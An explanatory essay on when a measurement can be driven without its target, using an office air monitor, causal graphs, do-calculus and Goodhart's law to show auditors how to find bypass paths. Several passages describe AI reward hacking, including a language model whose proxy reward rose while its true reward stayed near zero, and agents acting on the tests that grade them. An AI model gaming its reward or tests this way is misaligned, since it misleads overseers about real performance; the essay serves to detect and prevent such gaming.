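# When a measurement can be driven without its target: the causal conditions and how to check them

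## What it means to drive a measurement without its target

People often can't directly observe what they care about, so they measure something easier and act on that. Schools use test scores to measure learning, and lenders use credit scores to judge whether borrowers will repay. Such a measurement works well enough while it tracks its target, but anyone who gains from a better score has a reason to look for ways to change the score without changing the target. Whether such a way exists depends on what causes the score, and a designer or auditor can often find out before anyone has exploited it.

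Suppose the owner of an office building puts an air monitor in one large room. The monitor draws in air through a small inlet, counts the fine particles in it and records a figure every hour. The owner judges the building manager by that figure, and lower is better. The manager can lower it by filtering the air in the whole room or by cleaning only the air at the monitor's inlet. If he cleans only the air at the inlet, the people at the desks breathe the same air as before.

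The target, T, is the quantity someone cares about, which in the office is the level of particles in the air people breathe. The measurement, M, is the recorded quantity that stands in for the target, such as the office monitor's reading. Many writers call it a proxy. The optimiser is whoever or whatever chooses actions to raise or lower the measurement. In the office this is the manager, but elsewhere it may be a firm, an AI agent or the training process that shapes one. An optimiser need not be dishonest. A manager who sincerely believed that a filter at the monitor's inlet improved the room's air would get the same low reading while the air stayed dirty.

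A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on the other (Kennaway 2015, *When causation does not imply correlation*). In the office graph, arrows run from the room filters to the room air, from the room air to the air at the inlet, and from there to the figure. Another arrow runs from the inlet filter to the air at the inlet. Effects travel along directed paths, which are chains of arrows that all point the same way. The path from the room filters to the figure passes through the target, the room air, but the path from the inlet filter does not. A bypass path is a directed path from one of the optimiser's actions to the measurement that does not pass through the target. Driving a measurement without its target means moving M along a bypass path without bringing about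 the change in T that the new figure would lead a reader to expect.

Something similar may have happened in Delhi. The Tribune's *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi* reports that the Aam Aadmi Party accused the Delhi government of sprinkling water around pollution monitoring stations to lower their readings. The accusation comes from a rival party and rests on social media videos. Experts in The New Indian Express' *Mist spray falls short in Delhi pollution fight* say that mist spraying controls dust mainly near the sprayer. Spraying near a station could therefore change the air there far more than the air across the city, though one of the experts doubts that it can control the finest particles at all.

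### Selecting low readings and lowering a reading

Suppose the owner has a hundred rooms like this one, each with its own monitor, and nobody has touched an inlet. She wants a clean room for a colleague with asthma, so she picks the one with the lowest reading. This is selection, because she chooses a room by its value of M without changing the causes of M. Cleaner air produces lower readings, so the room she picks will probably have cleaner air than most.

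The manager, by contrast, wants one particular room to show a low figure, so he intervenes, meaning that he sets some variable from outside. The effect on the air depends on which variable he sets. The owner cannot work out that effect from the records of the hundred rooms, however many years they cover, because no room in those records had a filter at its inlet.

Selection concerns E[T | M ≤ m], the average particle level among rooms whose figure is m or lower. Intervention concerns E[T | do(a)], the average particle level after somebody carries out the action a. If a is putting the filter at the inlet, E[T | do(a)] equals the average level without the filter, no matter how far the figure drops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected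 proxy also has the highest expected target. A proxy therefore needs validation "under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide".

### Two laws and four kinds of failure

The best-known statement about measurements that fail under use comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate whose relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly most severely for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation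 and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that such regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell's parallel law that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. The version most people know is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is a level of M that somebody has to reach, not the T defined above.

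These statements describe a collapse and leave open how it comes about. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated four mechanisms in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and took most of his examples from basketball:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high measurement also selects for the error in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3".
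- Extremal: at extreme values the relationship seen among ordinary values may no longer hold. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: somebody intervenes on the measurement by a route that does not move the target. A person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball.
- Adversarial: an agent with its own goals responds to the way others use the measurement. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

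Regressional and extremal failure require only selection. Suppose each room's figure is the true particle level plus a random error, M = T + noise. The lowest of a hundred figures will usually include an error that lowered it, so the air in that room will be somewhat worse than its figure. This happens whatever caused the error. The owner should still choose that room, since on average its air is cleaner than the others'. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal failure with wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design range. Anyone who uses such gauges to pick the windiest sites will encounter this problem without having changed the gauges or the wind.

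Causal failure requires an action, and the outcome depends on where in the graph the action enters. *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes it from the other kinds of failure by whether it disappears when one samples a case with a high measurement instead of causing the high measurement. Garrabrant gives the example of a person who chooses between algorithms by their scores on test inputs. Causal failure cannot arise here, because the choice does not change how any of the algorithms performs. In 2017 he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, which he attributed to most AI not acting in the kind of environment where it would matter. Examples are easier to find now that software agents can act on the tests used to grade them.

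Adversarial failure usually depends on causes as well, because the agent must be able to change some cause of the measurement. The owner who takes the room with the lowest figure is only selecting. But if the manager knows that she chooses this way and wants her to take a certain room, he can clean the air at the instrument's inlet beforehand, and her selection then depends on his intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe agents who make regressional or extremal failure worse by selection alone, without changing any variable in the graph.

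### What can happen to the target

When the manager's figure falls, the air may have improved too, as the owner wanted. Three other results are possible, and they call for different responses.

The measurement may change while the target stays the same. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this in a way that applies to people seeking credit. A statistician uses unmanipulated past data to estimate how an outcome y depends on a characteristic x, then publishes the resulting prediction rule, in which x has the coefficient β. Future applicants can present x + a instead of x, where a is manipulation. The outcome still depends on the true x, so a changes the prediction but not the outcome. If manipulation costs the applicant (c/2)a², the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c.

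In this version of the model every applicant manipulates by the same amount, so all predictions rise together. The ranking of the applicants does not change, and neither does the correlation between prediction and outcome. A statistician who checked only the correlation would find nothing wrong, although every single prediction is off. (Hennessy and Goodhart show that lowering the intercept of the rule corrects the error.)

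The target may also get worse as the measurement improves. If the manager has one budget for filters and moves money from the room to the inlet, the figure falls and the air deteriorates, because the bypass path draws on the same resources as the path through the target. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill, which left the country with more of them than before. They note that the history is doubtful, and the story is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for showing how often it occurs. The possibility of such harm needs to be checked in each case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that the known mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always reduces performance on the target.

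A measurement and its target can stop correlating even when the optimiser changed the measurement only through the target, so the lost correlation does not by itself show a failure. For example, let T be the true temperature of a room and M a thermostat's reading of it, which contains a little error. The thermostat affects the reading only by heating or cooling the air in the room, so the graph has no bypass path. On a cold night it keeps the reading up by keeping the room warm. The reading hardly varies, because the thermostat cancels nearly all the swings that the weather would have caused. The remaining variation in the true temperature comes mostly from the sensor's error, since the thermostat heats the room a little whenever the sensor reads slightly low.

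Kennaway simulated controllers of this type. In the simplest one, the output, which stands for the heat, changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the set value and the controlled variable. The controlled variable is the sum of that output and an outside disturbance. With an error-free sensor, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it directly controls and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it does not affect. When Kennaway added noise to the measurement, the true quantity had a correlation of only 0.132 with the controller's reading of it and −0.990 with the noise.

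Whether a measurement and its target stay correlated is thus weak evidence of whether somebody has driven the measurement without the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) proposes checking whether goal and proxy remain correlated as someone optimises the proxy. If they do not, one can suspect that the optimising no longer helps, which the paper calls the "weak" case. In its "strong" case, the expected goal falls as the proxy rises. Both definitions cover cases with a high proxy, whatever made it high. The check gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, but anyone who treated it as conclusive would wrongly decide that the thermostat's measurement had been driven without its target and that the credit applicants' had not.

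An optimiser can drive a measurement M without its target T if some action within its reach can move M without the corresponding change in T. The first step in checking for this is to draw the causal graph of the measurement and look for directed paths from the optimiser's actions to M that avoid T. Some of these paths will be too difficult or too obscure for anyone to take, so the second step is to judge which of them this particular optimiser will use. The next steps are to check the sensors, where a path can be short and easy to overlook, and to test the measurement by intervening before relying on it. The last step is to remove the remaining paths or the optimiser's reason to use them.

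## Drawing the causal graph of a measurement

An auditor can draw the causal graph of a measurement by starting at the recorded figure and working backwards. At each variable she asks what else could change it, and she stops when the optimiser can't affect any of the remaining causes. Then she lists everything the optimiser can do and draws an arrow from each action to whatever it changes. Working in both directions helps her find causes she would miss by working in only one. For example, if she works backwards from the office monitor's figure, she will come to the air at the inlet, but she may not think of a filter there until she asks what the building manager could do.

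For the office monitor, the graph should include:

- The target and its parts. The owner cares about the air people breathe, which means the air at each desk during working hours.
- Whatever lies between the target and the sensor. Air from the desks has to reach the monitor, so the air around the monitor and the air at its inlet each need a node.
- The state of the sensor. The figure also depends on the calibration of the particle counter and on how fast the monitor draws in air.
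- The reporting channel. Somebody or something stores the hourly figures, averages them and decides how to treat missing hours.
- The person or program that scores. Here the owner turns a month of figures into a judgement about the manager.
- Every action open to the optimiser. The manager can run the room filters, open windows, put a filter at the inlet, move the monitor or have it serviced. He may also be able to mark an hour's figure as faulty.

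The list of actions should include ones that seem unlikely or dishonest. The auditor should judge whether the manager would take them only after she has finished drawing the graph, because otherwise she will leave out paths without noticing.

### Where the measurement stands relative to the target

In a 2025 post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz starts from the graph I → T → M, in which an intervention I changes the target T, and the target changes the measurement M. Real proxies often have a different causal relationship to the target. The post builds on earlier diagrams that place a proxy in one of four positions: an effect of the target, a cause of it, a sibling that shares a cause with it, or unconnected to it.

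The office monitor's figure and the result of a water test are both effects of their targets. A water test that checks for a few common contaminants will miss anything that is not on its list. If the optimiser can choose the list, he can fill it with chemicals that are unlikely to be in the water.

Money causes happiness, so someone might pursue money as a proxy for happiness. This works until more money stops adding much happiness. After that, the pursuit mostly uses up free time and friendships, which also cause happiness. With this kind of proxy, T comes after M, so no path from an action to M passes through T. The auditor therefore has to check whether the effect continues from M to T. If the owner judged the manager by how many hours the room filters ran, the manager could run them all day with worn-out filter material.

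When an employer hires people by a test, the test result is a sibling of the target, job performance. Skill helps applicants pass the test and do the job well, but passing the test doesn't cause good work. If the questions leak, passing also depends on having seen them, and that path doesn't involve skill. Studying the subject raises both the test result and later performance by improving skill, even though the path from studying to the result doesn't go through performance. With siblings, then, the paths to worry about are those that avoid the shared cause.

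Some proxies have no causal connection to the target. Over the last 200 years the number of pirates fell while the world's average temperature rose, but increasing the number of pirates would not cool the planet. People make less obvious versions of this mistake when they search a large dataset for anything that correlates with what they want. Someone who searched national statistics for correlates of economic growth might build amusement parks because their number happened to correlate with growth.

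A measurement's position in the causal graph can depend on the procedure as well as on the variables. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, give the example of statins, a common type of heart drug. In a study that uses medical records, a patient's actual statin use affects what the record shows. In a double-blind trial, the recorded variable is the patient's assignment to the drug, which affects whether she takes it. The arrow between the recorded variable and actual use points the other way in the trial, so an auditor can't draw it without knowing how the data were produced.

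### The causal account of validity

Psychologists have long disagreed about what makes a test valid, and one answer depends on the direction of this arrow. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. They contrast this with theories based on correlation. Suppose the room filters run on a timer, and running them longer makes the air cleaner and the electricity bill higher. The bill would correlate well with clean air, but it would not measure the air, because smoke in the room would not change the bill. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers who validate a test should study the processes that carry the attribute's effect to the score. For the monitor, those processes are the part of the graph between the room air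 and the figure.

Larroulet Philippi (2021, *Valid for What?*) objects that this definition doesn't say how much of the variation in scores must come from the attribute. On a strict reading, every variation in the attribute must cause a variation in the score, and nothing else may affect the score. No real test would qualify, since an intelligence test, for example, has a finite number of questions and can't register every difference in intelligence, and motivation and mood also affect the score. On a lenient reading, only some variations in the attribute need to cause some variations in the score. A survey of leisure travel might then be a valid measure of intelligence, if intelligence slightly affects income and income affects travel.

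Larroulet Philippi considers a possible reply from Borsboom and colleagues. They distinguish a valid test from an "optimal" one, so they could say that the travel survey is valid but a very poor instrument. He doubts that this helps, because researchers use "valid" to approve instruments, and under this lenient reading a critic would have to say that a biased test is still valid. He concludes that one has to ask what an instrument is valid for.

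His most relevant example is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has seventeen questions. He argues that the scale can be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another. But some of its questions concern sleep, so a drug that helped people sleep without affecting their depression could improve their scores, a point he takes from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga.

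Depression affects the score in both uses, but in a trial of a sleeping drug, the treatment acts directly on another cause of the score. An auditor can therefore treat the arrow from T to M as necessary but not sufficient. The lenient reading is too weak for her, because a monitor with an exposed inlet satisfies it. The strict reading is stronger than she needs, because an optimiser can't change M through a cause that nobody can influence. She needs T to have a substantial effect on M, and she needs this optimiser to be unable to influence the other causes of M.

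A newer account, *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this. It requires a causal relationship "of sufficient strength" between attribute and outcome, and distinguishes the validity potential of a procedure from the realised validity of particular outcomes. The office monitor may have excellent validity potential, as a laboratory could confirm, but the figures it recorded after the manager fitted his inlet filter have very little realised validity.

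### Giving the error its own node

Hernán and Cole represent the other causes of a measurement with a node U, the measurement error, which stands for all the factors other than the true value T that determine the recorded value M. The graph becomes T → M ← U. They note that people usually leave U out of graphs used to study confounding (a shared cause of two variables) or selection.

Hernán and Cole's main example is a study of whether statin use, A, causes liver damage, Y. Researchers may record both variables with error, so the graph has two error nodes, U_A and U_Y. Hernán and Cole classify the errors by two properties. The errors are dependent if something affects both. An error is differential if the true value of the other variable affects it.

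| Type of error | What the graph contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, nondifferential | No link between the errors, and no arrow into an error from the other variable | Haphazard mistakes in data entry |
| Dependent, nondifferential | A shared cause of both errors | In a phone interview, a patient's memory affects her answers about both the drug and the disease |
| Independent, differential | An arrow from one variable to the error in the other | Patients with dementia misremember which drugs they took; doctors monitor statin patients more closely |
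| Dependent, differential | A shared cause of both errors and an arrow from a variable to an error | A combination of these settings |

In the most important case here, doctors suspect that statins harm the liver, so they watch patients on statins more closely than other patients and may record more damage in them, without meaning to mislead anyone. The graph has an arrow from the treatment to the error in the outcome, A → U_Y. Hernán and Cole show that with an arrow like this, the measured treatment and the measured outcome would be associated even if statins did no harm.

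The same structure describes a bypass path. Put the optimiser's action a in the place of the treatment, and suppose for simplicity that M = T + U. Then the effect of the action on the average figure splits into two parts:

change in E[M] = change in E[T] + change in E[U]

Each change compares the average after do(a) with the average when nobody takes the action. Suppose the room air and the monitor's figure are both at 30. If the manager runs the room filters and the air improves to 8, T falls by 22 and U does not change. If he filters only the air entering the monitor's inlet and the figure drops to 8, T does not change and U falls by 22. The owner sees the figure drop by 22 in both cases.

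An error that no action can influence makes a figure less precise, but the optimiser can't use it to push the figure in a chosen direction. So a noisy monitor behind a locked grille may be harder to drive without its target than an accurate one with an exposed inlet. The graph doesn't show how large these effects are. Hernán and Cole point out that causal diagrams can describe the structure of a bias but not its size, and that drawing them takes detailed knowledge of how the study collected its data.

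### Three common drawing errors

Mateusz classifies mistakes about a causal graph by whether they concern structure (which variables and arrows exist), function (how a variable's value depends on its causes) or randomness (how the chance components are distributed). An owner who thinks the inlet filter can't affect the figure is wrong about structure. If she thinks doubling the number of room filters will halve the particle level, when it would barely lower it, she is wrong about function. If she believes the monitor's random error is about 1 when it is about 10, she is wrong about randomness.

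The post also distinguishes three reasons for such a mistake. The person may have learned the wrong graph (a learning failure), or learned the right graph for circumstances that have since changed (a transfer failure). Or the graph may have been adequate until the person's own intervention made it inadequate, which Mateusz calls a non-interference failure.

Mateusz fits Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure into this scheme. Causal failure is a mistake about structure, and extremal failure is a mistake about function. In adversarial failure, the environment has changed by the time of the intervention. He attributes regressional failure to a direct connection from the intervention to the measurement, but this doesn't fit selection. An owner who picks the lowest of a hundred figures from monitors nobody has touched changes nothing in the graph, so the scheme works better for actions than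 for selection.

An auditor checks for structural mistakes first, because the auditor won't go on to examine a path that is missing from the graph. Three such mistakes are easy to make with the office monitor.

**The target node can be too coarse.** Suppose the auditor draws one node for "the air in the room". That includes the air at the inlet, so she draws the arrow from the inlet filter into that node. Every path now appears to pass through the target, and the measurement looks safe. Splitting the node into the air at the desks and the air at the inlet reveals the path that avoids the desks.

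This error is easy to make when the target is vague. Hernán and Cole discuss body mass index, which researchers compute from weight and height and use as a measurement of "adiposity". That word covers several physiological quantities that are hard to define exactly, so it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on adiposity. A person can lower her body mass index by losing fat or by losing muscle, and a single node would not distinguish the two. The auditor should split a node whenever the optimiser can change one part of it without changing the rest.

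The auditor leaves out the sensor when she draws an arrow straight from the room air to the number in the log, as though the monitor were always accurate. Her list of actions includes the manager having the monitor serviced. Servicing affects the logged number only by changing the monitor's calibration, which has no node in her graph. When an action on the list has no node to point to, the graph is probably missing one. The same check applies to the reporting channel. If the manager can mark hours as faulty, the graph needs a node for which hours count towards the average.

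**An action can add an arrow to the graph.** In the records of the hundred rooms, the air at each inlet always matched the air in the room. An auditor who drew her graph from those records would see no reason to add any cause of the inlet air besides the room air. But once the manager fits a filter, the air at the inlet depends mostly on the filter.

Mateusz argues that, strictly speaking, intervening on the variables in a correct causal graph can't change the graph. If so, the manager didn't change the causal structure, though it may look that way. The old graph left out a variable on which one of its arrows depended. In the office, this variable is whether there is a filter at the inlet, and its value had always been "no".

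Manheim describes the problem differently in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, writing that an action may itself change the causal structure. His example is somebody who removes birds because they eat crops, without considering that the birds also eat other pests. Under either description, the auditor has to add the arrow by thinking about actions nobody has taken yet.

### Where the arrows come from

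The most dependable arrows usually come from engineering knowledge, because somebody designed the instrument and can explain what changes its output. For example, the light tunnel is a laboratory device with a main lamp, light sensors and small local LEDs. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) publishes a causal graph in which the direct causes of one sensor's reading are the lamp's red, green and blue settings and two LED inputs. If someone used this reading to measure the lamp's brightness, the LEDs would provide a bypass path, much like the filter at the office inlet.

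Graphs this complete are unusual, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* notes that a known causal graph is rarely available in real-world applications. Engineering knowledge becomes less reliable further from the instrument. The maker of the office monitor knows how the counter works, but not how air moves around the desks or what the manager is allowed to do. A manual also describes the instrument as designed, and the installed instrument may differ.

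Experiments can fill some of these gaps. If the auditor fits a filter at the inlet for a day and checks the air at the desks with a second instrument, she has good evidence about that arrow under that day's conditions, but the result may not hold under others. Closing a door near the monitor might make no difference while the ventilation is on and a large difference when it is off. Manheim argues more generally that even randomised trials don't let people infer causal structure well unless they test the full set of combinations. Ten factors that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

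A third source is causal discovery, the use of algorithms to infer cause and effect from data. These algorithms are hard to evaluate because the true graph is usually unknown. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) therefore introduced the light tunnel and a wind tunnel, whose causal effects the researchers know, and scored algorithms by how well they recovered the true graph. In one configuration of the wind tunnel, a controller sets the fans to hold the pressure steady. This resembles the thermostat that keeps a room warm, where the heating strongly affects the temperature but can have hardly any correlation with it.

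Data can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. *FADO* (2026) used 10,000 observations from the light tunnel to test several methods of estimating how much each variable affects an outcome. One sensor had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.90 with it, because the tunnel's controls determined both almost completely. TreeSHAP, a common method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, ranked this sensor highest. A method that used the published graph to adjust for other variables correctly discounted the sensor. The method that *FADO* proposes gave such sensors some weight, though its measure of uncertainty flagged them.

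The conditions were favourable because the device had set all its controls at random and no hidden shared cause could distort the results. A high rank may still be right for prediction, because a sensor can carry information about the outcome without affecting it. But an auditor who read the ranking as a list of causes would have ranked a false arrow first. Causal discovery seems most useful to her for suggesting arrows to check in other ways.

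Manheim is more pessimistic about the whole task. Garrabrant had suggested inferring the causal structure statistically and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* responds that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of variables grows. When a reader asked in what sense this was true, Manheim pointed to a paper and said that computational complexity was not his area, so the claim is best treated as provisional. The number of possible causal graphs without loops does grow quickly, from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five.

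Auditing a single instrument is easier than this suggests. The auditor only needs to graph the causes of one figure that one manager can influence, and people built most of the apparatus between the manager and the figure. Manheim's warning applies more strongly when an optimiser can act in many ways on a system that nobody fully understands, such as an economy or an ecosystem. He expects such mistakes to appear when AI systems are fully deployed and not in earlier tests, where people have usually specified the environment well.

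An auditor who is unsure about an arrow should draw it and mark it as uncertain. Leaving it out also makes a claim, that one variable has no direct effect on the other, and she would need evidence for that. An unnecessary arrow only takes some time to check later, whereas a missing one can hide a path that is enough for the optimiser to drive the measurement without its target.

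## Finding paths to the measurement that avoid the target

An auditor can search a causal graph for bypass paths mechanically. She deletes the target and every arrow into or out of it, then follows the remaining arrows forward from each action. Any path that reaches the measurement is a bypass path, and if no path reaches it, the graph has none.

What she can conclude depends on where the actions lead:

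- If every directed path from the actions to the measurement runs through the target, the optimiser can move the measurement only by moving the target.
- If some action affects the measurement and has no path to the target, the optimiser can move the measurement alone.
- If the actions affect both by different routes, the sizes of the effects decide.

### When every path runs through the target

Suppose the office monitor sits behind a locked grille, only the owner can touch its records, and the building manager can do nothing except run filters that clean the whole room evenly. Imagine that something held the room air at 40 whatever the filters did. Running them would then make no difference to the monitor's figure. In symbols:

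P(M | do(T), do(action)) = P(M | do(T))

The left side is the probability of each possible figure when somebody sets the target to a given value and the manager takes the action. The right side is the same probability without the action. The two are equal because the action cannot affect the figure once the target is fixed.

This follows from the third rule of do-calculus, a set of three rules for working out the effects of interventions from a causal graph. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(x) as replacing the function that normally determines X with a constant and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. Because do(T) describes a change to the model, it doesn't require anyone to be able to hold the room air at 40 in practice.

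The third rule in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) gives the conditions for adding or deleting an intervention without affecting the probability of the outcome. To delete the intervention from the left side of the equation, the auditor removes all arrows into T and all arrows into the intervention. The rule then requires T to separate the intervention from M in the remaining graph.

To check for separation, she looks at every chain of arrows between the action and M, whichever way the arrows point. Two arrows that meet head to head, as in → C ←, block a chain because two causes of the same thing can be unrelated. This block fails only if T is C or an effect of C.

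The arrows into the action have been removed, so every chain from it to M starts with an arrow pointing away from it. If all the other arrows in the chain also point forwards, the chain is a directed path to M. Every such path ran through T, and the arrows into T have been removed too, so none remains. If some arrow points backwards, two arrows meet head to head at some variable C. Nothing points into T, so C can't be T or a cause of T, and the chain is blocked at C. T therefore separates the action from M, and the third rule allows the auditor to delete the action.

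The equation requires somebody to set T, and comparing cases in which T happened to have the same value can give a different answer. Suppose humid weather brings more particles into the room and also makes the monitor read too high. An auditor takes the recorded hours when the particle level was 40 and compares those with the filters on to those with the filters off. If the level was 40 even with the filters on, the weather was probably humid, so the monitor probably read too high. The filters would seem to raise the reading at a constant particle level, although the graph contains no bypass path.

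### When an action affects only the measurement

The filter at the monitor's inlet has a directed path to the figure and none to the air at the desks. The third rule shows that this action leaves the target alone:

P(T | do(action)) = P(T)

The proof is almost the same. With the arrows into the action removed, every chain from the action to T starts with an arrow pointing away from the action. No directed path leads from the action to T, so two arrows must meet head to head somewhere along each chain, which blocks it. The result holds for any strength of the inlet filter and any mathematical form of the effects. If the filter has any effect on the figure, the measurement is separable.

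*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning on a proxy reward that favoured certain surface features in its answers. The researchers also tracked a separate true reward. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. These averages are better evidence than the two rewards' near-zero correlation, because they show that one rose while the other didn't. They don't establish the causal graph, since the true reward could also have stayed flat because helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

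In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the failure of this method as D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y. D is the language model's response, X its surface features (such as length, bullet points and a confident tone), Ŷ the reward model's estimate, Y the true preference and U the unobserved aspects of that preference. D has a directed path to Ŷ but none to Y, so in this graph no response could satisfy people better than any other. A real response also has content, which affects both the preference and the estimate. When the graph includes content, whether a response that raises the estimate also satisfies people better depends on the sizes of the effects.

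### When actions affect both

Suppose the room air and the monitor's figure both start at 40, and the owner wants the figure at 25 or lower. The manager can run the room filters, filter the air at the inlet, or switch on a fan that blows cleaner air from a vent past the monitor but stirs up dust around the desks.

| Action | Change in reading per unit | Change in room per unit | Units needed to reach 25 | Room air afterwards |
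|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room filtering | −0.1 | −0.1 | 150 | 25 |
| Inlet filtering | −1 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Badly placed fan | −0.5 | +0.2 | 30 | 46 |

The owner sees a reading of 25 in all three cases.

A manager can also combine actions. In a linear model, each unit of an action always has the same effect, and effects add up. The list t gives the effect of one unit of each action on the target, and m gives the effects on the measurement. In the office, t = (−0.1, 0, 0.2) and m = (−0.1, −1, −0.5). If x lists how much of each action the manager takes, the target changes by t·x, the sum of each amount times its effect, and the measurement changes by m·x. The measurement is separable if some x gives t·x = 0 while m·x is not zero.

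We assume for now that the manager can increase or decrease every activity. M is then separable exactly when m is not a multiple of t.

*Proof.* Suppose m = λt for some number λ. If t·x = 0, then m·x = λ(t·x) = 0. Any mix that leaves the target unchanged therefore also leaves the measurement unchanged, so M is not separable.

Now suppose m is not a multiple of t. If t is zero, no action affects T, and at least one affects M, because m can't be zero as well. If t is not zero, take x = m − ((m·t)/(t·t))t. Then t·x = m·t − m·t = 0. Since m is x plus a multiple of t, m·x = x·x. This is a sum of squares, and it is greater than zero because x is not zero. So x changes M and leaves T unchanged, and M is separable. ∎

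When m is a multiple of t, every action changes the reading and the room in the same ratio, so the owner can work out the change in the room from the change in the reading without knowing what the manager did. When the ratios differ, the manager can combine two actions so that their effects on the room cancel while the reading still changes.

He can do this even if the owner locks the inlet. Two units of room filtering lower the room air by 0.2, and one unit of the fan raises it by 0.2. Together they lower the reading by 0.7 and leave the room air unchanged. About 43 units of room filtering and 21 of the fan bring the reading to 25 while the room air stays at 40. An auditor who looked only for a single action with no effect on the target would have missed this combination.

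The assumption that the manager can cut back on an action also matters. Suppose he has only the room filters and a small filter near the monitor, which lowers the reading by 0.5 per unit and the room's level by 0.05. If the room filters are off, anything he adds also cleans the room, so he can't change the reading alone. If they are already running, he can add one unit of the small filter and remove half a unit of room filtering, which lowers the reading by 0.45 and leaves the room's level unchanged. Even if he can't cut back, 30 units of the small filter lower the reading from 40 to 25 but the room's level only from 40 to 38.5. The measurement isn't strictly separable then, but the owner would still be badly misled, so the auditor should also compare the ratio of each action's effect on the reading to its effect on the room.

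Economists study a similar problem when employers tie pay to a measure of performance. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes such measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. In the office, the angle between m and t can measure distortion, while random error that no action affects adds risk without changing the angle. The cosine of the angle is about −0.36, whereas it would be 1 if the two lists pointed the same way. Moving the actions in the direction that lowers the reading fastest would therefore make the room slightly dirtier. The exact value depends on what counts as one unit of each action, so it is only meaningful if the units are comparable, for example in cost.

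### What past records can and can't show

Good past data are no protection against any of this. Suppose the true particle levels in the hundred untouched rooms have a standard deviation of 8, and each monitor adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between room and reading is then:

8 / √(8² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

From these records, a statistician would predict that a room whose reading is 15 lower has air about 14.8 lower. This is a good prediction for an owner choosing between rooms. But if the manager lowers the reading by 15, the air falls by 15 with the room filters, stays the same with the inlet filter and rises by 6 with the fan. The records contain no such interventions, so the statistician can't use them to distinguish these results.

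Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as selection alone, in which they keep only cases whose proxy value exceeds a threshold and then raise the threshold. They call the result "benign" if goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, because the average goal then keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the remaining cases falls towards zero. With the office's numbers, and selecting for low readings instead of high ones, the average room air would improve by about 0.98 for each unit of reading at strict thresholds.

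Interventions may leave traces in later data. If half of the hundred managers each lower their readings by 15 at the inlet, regardless of how clean their rooms are, the correlation drops from 0.99 to about 0.73. If all of them do, the correlation returns to 0.99, for the same reason as with the credit applicants.

The summary of a 2026 talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues that in AI systems, a correlation between a surrogate metric and its target doesn't show that improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation increases. It proposes checking whether each proposed improvement in the surrogate comes with a matching improvement in the target. For the office, that means comparing the changes in the table's two middle columns.

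The manager may be able to lower the reported value without touching the air or the monitor. Suppose he takes ten readings of the same room and reports the lowest. If each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest will be about 1.5 below the true value on average. Although every reading is genuine, his choice of which one to report affects M and has no path to T, so it creates a bypass path.

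Random error is therefore harmless only if the optimiser can't choose among its results. The size of the error also limits what he can gain. The lowest of a hundred readings would be only about 2.5 below the truth, far short of the 15 he needs. But with a cheaper monitor whose error had a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of ten readings would be about 15 below the truth. In a room at 40, that reading would on average meet the limit without any filters.

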